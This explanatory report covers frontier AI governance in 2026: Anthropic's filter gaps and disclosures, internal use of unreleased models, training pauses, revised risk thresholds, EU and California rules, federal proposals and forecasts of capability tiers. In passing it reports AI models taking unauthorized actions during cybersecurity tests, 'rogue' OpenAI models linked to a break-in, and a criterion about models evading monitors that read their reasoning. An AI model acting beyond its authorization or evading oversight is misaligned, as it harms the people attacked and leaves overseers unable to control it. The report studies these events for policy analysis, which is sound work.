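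This is fairly good evidence that the gap did not lead to widespread misuse, but the search was least thorough where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, and dangerous requests from a red-teamer would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, the whole group could still contain up to about 35 concerning transcripts, at 95% confidence, even though none were found in the 30. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognizing harmful requests.

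Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in the real world, partly because most conversations were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

A second failure involved a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to its models. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the unauthorized access had lasted several weeks.

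The public knows about these failures because Anthropic disclosed them. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, so the August report moderately reassured him, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst ones. Developers that have disclosed no such failures may also have had them but not looked for them.

### Misuse that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include biological misuse, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

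The cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was a case of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This is weak evidence that the stronger filters worked, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

The report also can't show how common biological misuse is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases. It does show that the danger is more than hypothetical and that a developer needs ways to find misuse that its filters miss.

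### Release inside the company

A developer may keep a model from the public but still use it widely among its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2. When Anthropic disclosed the model in August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with a wide margin of error, and was noticeably better at many internal tasks.

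Keeping Model 2 inside the company greatly reduced the number of people who could misuse it in biology. This did much less to reduce the danger from AI research, because employees could still use the model to build its successor.

Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests when the company disclosed it. If a developer ties its most thorough tests to public release, its own researchers may rely on a stronger, less tested model. Outsiders also find out late. The public read the August report a month after the period it covered ended on July 15.

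In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents during cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

That account came from an instance of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal documents and asked to review the draft. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticized the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about model alignment. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair but kept the incident redacted, so outsiders could not judge how much it mattered.

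Anthropic has since adopted a rule for internal use. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve future models. The wait is experimental. Anthropic will have to decide which models count, and it is unclear whether Model 2's lead of 1.5 points would have been enough.

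### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic paused some training twice in 2026, for different reasons. The first pause followed two incidents reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in one of them, and that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The models involved in the incidents were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test.

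According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams during the pause, and had researchers who normally train new models work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. This resembled an if-then commitment, except that the trigger was an incident instead of a capability finding.

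In November, Amodei announced the second pause, which no incident had prompted. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had, and said it would wait longer if necessary. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

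Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead considered how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

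Both views can be true, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Research continues while the large training run is delayed, so the run can use better methods when it begins in January. The estimate covers only the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which could slow progress further.

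The 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay, because a single late training run delays only one model, while the wait delays the use of every new model in building the next, and the lost time adds up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

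Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for this are about two months and three and a half to five months, if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the assumption that the rule would apply to every improvement is generous. Lifland supports the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

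The pause on general releases instead protects the public from misuse of models whose filters are not good enough, but it does not stop Anthropic from using those models itself. If the pause lasts, the gap between the models the company has and those outsiders can examine will grow, and more models will be in Model 2's position.

### Models that a developer cannot take back

The options above assume that the developer keeps control of the model's weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or an identity check. Users can also retrain the model, so its refusals may not last. The developer cannot suspend access, as Anthropic did in June, if it later discovers that the model has reached a tier.

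An open-weight developer therefore needs to show, before it publishes the weights, that the model is below the threshold without any safeguards and will probably stay below it after other people have improved it. A finding of "cannot rule out" is a much stronger reason to hold back an open-weight model than a closed one, because the developer cannot add protections later.

One remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this for cybersecurity with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

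That result gives no assurance about biology, since a model can get worse at hacking without losing any of its knowledge of viruses. To place K3.1 Pro in a biological tier, an assessor would need test results for the published weights, including versions retrained to remove refusals. Moonshot made the weights public on November 4, so any safeguard it develops now will protect only people who choose to use it.

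Open-weight models also limit how long a closed developer's filters remain useful. In December, the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from general benchmarks that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. If its biological abilities lagged by the same amount, it would match closed models from early September, three months after Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as CB-1. The lag in biology may be longer, and general benchmarks alone can't establish a model's tier. But once an open-weight model can give an attacker the same help, blocking the request on Fable 5 will no longer prevent the harm. Under Google DeepMind's policy, that could justify weaker safeguards.

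## Who sets the tiers and who may change them

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for CB-2, its tier for novel weapons. The tier had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that limits the development of such weapons. Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and judged it to be below the new threshold. In August, The Next Web reports, the company said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new definition.

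No regulator had to approve the change. Each developer writes its own thresholds and amends them by publishing a new version of its policy. Under Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic authorized the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report.

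### What the May revision changed

Anthropic wrote in its change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". It listed "minor terminology changes" as a separate item, which suggests that it saw the new threshold as more than a change of wording. However, ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, reports that Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, described the change as a clarification.

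| | Before May 26, 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Example of who uses it | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19, as described in February | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

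The last row makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model can now qualify by enabling a less destructive weapon. The full definition in Anthropic's current policy also adds details that are more useful to an assessor than the word "significantly". It compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, and it suggests that the specialists the model would replace number in the hundreds worldwide.

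The first row makes the threshold harder to reach and matters most for current models. A model that speeds up a team of experts may help significantly without replacing any of them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably do this, so it would have been hard to argue that the model was below the old threshold.

The revision probably affected Mythos 5's classification more than its filters, since Anthropic broadened the filters without finding that the model had reached CB-2. But because it had not made that finding, Anthropic could narrow the public model's filters in August without showing that they still met its plan for CB-2. The plan also calls for Anthropic to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. Governments would have had a clear occasion to act if Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2.

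### The argument that such thresholds do not bind

The case against these changes has two premises. The first is that a commitment binds a company only if the company keeps it even when that means delaying a product or accepting a restriction that staff think is pointless. Any company can promise safeguards for a model far more capable than the ones it has. Mowshowitz wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think crossing it "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model tend to find reasons why it shouldn't.

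The second premise is that companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. Several of Anthropic's revisions fit this premise, though one of them changed a safeguard instead of a threshold.

| Date | Change | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher threshold | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling this threshold out was becoming harder |
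| May 26, 2026 | CB-2 requires a substitute for scarce experts | Mythos 5 launched two weeks later |
| July 8, 2026 | AI progress must also be twice the fastest pace seen without significant help from AI | The August Risk Report, covering the period to July 15, found that the pace had not yet doubled |

If both premises hold, the thresholds don't bind, because a company will have changed each one by the time it would have been costly.

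The dates alone are weak evidence for the second premise. If a company releases a model every six weeks, one day in three falls within the two weeks before a release, so some revisions will come just before a release by chance. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since each of these revisions removed a threshold, made one harder to reach or relaxed a safeguard. But other revisions made policies stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs.

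Even if companies rewrite inconvenient thresholds, their policies may still influence what they do. Mowshowitz takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add safeguards if its model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. The broad filters on Mythos 5 are an example of the second case. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

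On this view, outsiders have to trust the company's judgment at the time of release. An if-then commitment was meant to remove the need for that trust by fixing the company's response before it had a model to sell.

### The argument for replacing a bad threshold

Anthropic says in its defense that it set its early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure what they described. In its explanation of version 3.0, it wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests don't show that they are dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

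Keeping a bad threshold also misdirects safety work. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 threshold for self-replication, its engineers would have had less time for other dangers because they would have been guarding against one they no longer considered urgent.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. A critic could say that the company missed a deadline and then moved it. Anthropic said that a short interval leads to rushed testing, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

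The more serious problem Anthropic foresaw was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it had in mind for its highest safety levels, which it had left largely undefined. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined the levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. It chose instead to restructure the policy openly, before its models reached those levels.

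That openness counts in Anthropic's favor, but a company can easily mistake an inconvenient threshold for a bad one. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. He wants them to need much better reasons for doing so than they do now, especially when a release is pending, and to accept some real disadvantages from rules they now think are mistaken.

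A company could answer much of this objection by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not yet started training. Anthropic would then have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old definition of CB-2. The drawback is that a mistaken threshold would stay in force for one more generation of models. A company could also report its findings under both definitions for several months. Anthropic came close to doing this in August, when it admitted that its models might give significant uplift.

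### Outside ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk policies, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the company revised its policy in October 2024. That put Anthropic in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's main objection was that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with broader descriptions. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated no company above "weak". These scores predate the 2026 revisions, so they can't show whether those revisions made the policies worse.

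In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that the 2024 version gave decisions to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the earlier policy had not specified any tests in full detail either, and that under the 2024 version the chief executive could only accept or reject a report arguing that a model was below a threshold. That is still a great deal of power, because accepting the report allows the release to go ahead.

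Such ratings make it harder for a company to weaken its policy unnoticed. But they mostly assess the written policy, so a company could score well with a demanding one that it later ignored or changed.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

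The clause spares legitimate users from filters that no longer stop an attacker, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a competitor released a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop from 10 to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. Other companies with the same clause could do likewise, each arguing that it had added almost nothing to an existing danger. Together they would make that danger harder to reverse, because withdrawing the first model would no longer remove it.

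A clause in Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction, committing the company to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Otherwise, Anthropic commits only to its own, more modest plans. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even a well-resourced group could not reliably get around, probably with security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels.

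The gap is also large for AI research. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to check them for signs of trouble. It recommends that companies prevent even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on internal use.

This clause can't lower safeguards below the company's own plans, but it may never take effect. If every developer waits until it is confident that the others are complying, none would adopt the stricter standard, even if all of them preferred it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue, has not yet arisen.

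An outside authority could solve this problem by imposing the same requirements on all developers at once. Anthropic says that third parties would probably be best placed to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

### What EU and California rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. For biological weapons, loss of control and two other dangers, signatories must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When they change their framework, they must record how and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

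California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which may set thresholds with several tiers. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Neither set of rules specifies what CB-2 or Critical should mean. If Anthropic had made its May revision in a framework covered by the California law, the law would have required it to publish a justification but would not have prevented the change. Still, a company that ignores its own published threshold can face a penalty, which a voluntary policy cannot impose.

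The laws resemble the companies' policies partly because legislators borrowed from them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, had become law. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code, with some material from the California law. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with either and said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

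OpenAI and Anthropic both respond to these legal duties with documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's definition refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

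For biology, OpenAI reuses its own definitions of High and Critical as Tiers 2 and 3 in the legal document. It adds a Tier 1 for models that offer little beyond public information or give minor help to experts.

The definitions differ for autonomy. The legal document places self-improvement under loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 there if its impact is broadly equivalent to that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A model could therefore be High for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra is, without reaching Tier 2. The document also has no equivalent of the fivefold speedup that would make a model Critical.

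The Code requires measurable tiers, but OpenAI's final decision is still "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal duties. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in other documents. California's rule on material changes applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, so a company can probably rewrite a threshold that appears only in its voluntary policy without having to justify the change.

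### Proposals for a common scale

Several American proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more control. They differ mainly in whether the government would set the tiers or only check how companies apply their own.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal system. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the plan, it would write state laws such as California's into federal law. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers, who would continually assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

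In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed binding federal standards for every developer's framework. Government examiners would check compliance, and private verifiers would assist them only once there was a strong market of verifiers able to resist capture by the companies they inspected. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory standards.

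*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, goes furthest toward a common scale. Under it, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would base the levels on nuclear facility categories and laboratory biosafety levels, test them against real incidents, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

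| Rule or proposal | Who defines the tiers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers, within set criteria | The EU's AI Office |
| California's act | Developers | The state attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Licensed private verifiers |
| ARI's August proposal | Developers, under binding federal standards | Government examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers |
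| November framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies |

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This is a risk threshold, so someone would have to estimate how likely the harm was. The numbers are low compared with the pandemic-scale harm in CB-2. Many current models might qualify if "threatened" covered any model that could contribute to such harm, but very few would if the government had to show that the harm was probable.

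### What a common scale would gain and cost

A common scale would make companies' findings easier to compare. Companies now use different definitions and, as GovAI found, different methods. With shared levels, a government could decide in advance what to do when any company's model reached one. Companies would also find it harder to move a threshold shortly before a launch.

Ratings on the scale would be comparable only if examiners shared tests, or at least rules for how much evidence is enough, as well as definitions. The Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities largely by the amount of radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. AI has no equivalent quantity, so two examiners could apply the same definition of "novel weapon" to the same model and disagree, as Anthropic's own staff might.

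In its review of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the main requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, including evaluations of severe risks, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. The institute thinks these would take several years to build. A government that made the requirements binding before then would have to accept weak evidence or block models that nobody could properly assess.

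Companies currently have most of the expertise on their own models, but governments have an advantage in some areas. OpenAI notes, for example, that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Embedded examiners could combine company and government knowledge, and would see the evidence that companies redact from public reports.

Companies can revise their tiers faster than governments can. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and a federal agency would struggle to revise a rule that often. The November framework's six-month deadline for its first set of levels is ambitious for a government, yet a company may release several models in that time. Slower revision helps when the rule is sound, because a developer can't change it to suit its next product. A law could fix the severity of harm and the procedure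 for changes, and let an agency update the tests more often. ARI's proposal comes close to this, since government, industry and independent experts would revise its standards in regular cycles.

The November scale would also need to cover AI research more clearly. Its categories are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress while remaining under human control would fit none of them, although it could cross Anthropic's AI research threshold.

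Secrecy could cancel much of the gain. Publishing detailed biological tests might help an attacker and would let developers train their models on the answers, but neither risk justifies hiding the definitions of the levels or the overall findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. Companies may be able to use it, but the public cannot tell whether it is stricter than the companies' own policies or whether a model has failed it.

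An American scale would also not cover developers in other countries, including the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open-weight models. Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their rules, including the evidence they require, so that they do not compete by lowering standards. Until they do, even a binding national scale might need some version of the competitor clauses, under which the government would decide when a foreign model justified relaxing the rules at home.

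## Forecasts of when a new tier will first be reached

A forecast that a model will "reach" a tier by a certain date could mean that the model will have the ability by then, that a test will have shown the ability, or that a company will have announced that the model has reached the tier. These events can happen far apart in time, and one can happen without the others. For example, OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, although no test had shown conclusively that the model could help a novice.

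Cybersecurity provides an example of the opposite. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, several experts thought OpenAI's models had apparently become Critical. OpenAI announced its first Critical rating on September 1, for a different model. A forecast of "Critical by the end of July" would have been right according to those experts but wrong according to OpenAI's announcements.

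### What prediction platforms ask

On a prediction platform, people estimate whether or when something will happen, and a resolution rule defines what counts as the answer. The question *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, on the platform Manifold, resolves "As reported by Anthropic", so traders are predicting when Anthropic will make an announcement. If Anthropic built an ASL-4 model and didn't report it, the question would stay open.

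In December 2025, traders put the chance of an announcement before July 2027 at 35%, and before July 2030 at 63%. They also gave 50% for before January 2028 and 48% for before July 2028, which is inconsistent, because any announcement before January 2028 is also before July 2028. Few people were trading, so nobody had corrected the error.

The estimates below date from 2025 and come from questions about specific tiers on Metaculus, another platform: *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025), *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025) and *Dates that Anthropic reports an AI reached these AI R&D risk levels* (2025). CBRN-4 was an earlier Anthropic threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

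| Announcement | Estimated date | Forecasters | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High in biology and chemistry | April 14, 2026 | 1 | OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025 |
| OpenAI reports Critical in biology and chemistry | August 16, 2027 | 1 | No such report |
| Anthropic reports CBRN-4 | October 16, 2027 | 3 | Anthropic now uses CB-2 |
| Anthropic reports AI R&D-4 | August 14, 2027 | 2 | Anthropic dropped the threshold |
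| Anthropic reports AI R&D-5 | February 22, 2028 | 2 | Anthropic replaced the threshold |

Each of these dates comes from one to three forecasters, so they are individual opinions more than the judgment of a crowd. The only forecaster in *Date that Google reports an AI reached CBRN uplift level 1* (2025) chose a date after June 2036 for Google's biological threshold.

The outcome of a forecasting question about AI's abilities can still depend on what companies announce. *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* had a deadline at the end of 2026, and traders at one point gave it a 64% chance. Its author planned to rely on AI companies' announcements but was unsure that they would disclose enough. A trader who was certain that models had the ability might therefore have bet against it anyway.

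### When a company changes the definition

The Metaculus question on AI R&D-4 stays open until 2041, but Anthropic dropped that threshold in February 2026. A model may well become able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher in August 2027, as the two forecasters expected. But Anthropic would have no reason to report reaching AI R&D-4, so the forecasters could be right about the ability without ever being scored as correct.

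If a tier is replaced while a forecasting question about it is still open, whoever runs the question can cancel it, leave it open, or apply the closest new definition. Applying a new definition changes what people were predicting. For example, CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help state weapons programs with moderate resources, while CB-2 covers models that could replace rare experts. A model that greatly sped up a state program without replacing its experts could meet the old definition but not the new one.

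A forecasting question can fix its definitions in advance so that later revisions don't change what is being predicted. *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions as published on December 19, 2023. Traders gave a 23% chance that a threshold for machine-learning work would be reached first, a 17% chance that it would be the one for helping an undergraduate make a known weapon, and a 15% chance that none would be reached by 2030. But OpenAI no longer tests its models against the 2023 definitions, so someone else has to decide whether a model meets them.

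Another option is to amend the question. *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* asked whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason. It required Anthropic to have found that a model qualified, and its author had provided for cancellation if Anthropic stopped disclosing such findings. In May 2025, the author updated the criteria to fit Anthropic's new thresholds, but the question still required a finding. When Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections later that month, it had not found that its model qualified, only that it could not rule this out.

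Some definitions stay in use long enough for a forecasting question to be answered clearly. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 wording for self-improvement. OpenAI was still using that framework when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026, so the rating answers the question.

Forecasters can also create a mismatch by combining different companies' tiers. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's post, treats OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CBRN-4 as a single level at which AI substantially helps experts develop novel threats. The two companies could announce years apart that a model has reached their tier, in which case a single forecast date would be wrong for at least one of them.

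### Surveys about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them to estimate the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, killing more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

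The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the study.

The experts may have imagined that a model able to match top virologists would also be very good at guiding beginners. Someone who learned that o3 had matched top virologists could therefore decide either that the danger had grown or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. The result does not by itself show that the experts should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

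Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the estimate of risk from lone attackers discussed earlier, and their median estimates were similar to its own.

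The institute later asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
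| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who find a task easy underestimate how hard it is for beginners. That explanation is speculative, and the group was small.

Participants in the first study expected AI to take much longer than it did to do well on a written test, while those in the second expected it to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. A forecast of when a model will pass a written test is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of when it will meet the definition of CB-1 or High.

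The second survey also suggests that o3 passing the test did not raise people's risk estimates as the first group had predicted. The new participants' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. This is only suggestive, because they were different people answering a slightly different question. Of the 65 who responded again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

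Participants expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

Surveys like these can be out of date by the time people read them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now collects weekly forecasts from several AI models, including on biological risk and on how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower. The institute says the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters. But these are mainly forecasts of harm, and a model could reach a new tier without any change in how often harm occurs.

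### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast when an autonomy tier will be reached is to assume a measured trend will continue. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviewed her January forecast of the 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two doublings in 2026 would have brought the horizon to 20 hours.

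Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the long-term trend. She put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The increase from 5 to 12 hours is about 1.3 doublings, and Cotra's median implied only 2.3 in the whole year.

By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. It may never be resolved exactly, because in June METR could no longer find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. A forecast about a test can therefore become unresolvable, even if nobody changes a definition, when models become too capable for the test to measure.

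The result also depends on which part of the trend a forecaster extends. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024, and every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the horizon would become about 11 times as long with a doubling time of 210 days and about 42 times as long with one of 135 days.

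Reaching a given horizon would not necessarily mean that AI could automate research. In the version on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt thought models probably would not complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He doubted that AI research would be fully automated by then even if they did. He thought automating it so soon would probably require an advance that broke the trend.

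Forecasters also extend trends in capability indexes, which combine many tests. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from how much AI speeds up software research with each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They infer that each recent point has brought a larger proportional speedup than earlier points did, and assume that the proportional speedup per point will keep growing linearly.

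On that basis, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in December 2027 if Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are accurate. The date would be July 2027 if AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier, because nearly all of the speedup would then have happened within a year, making the trend steeper.

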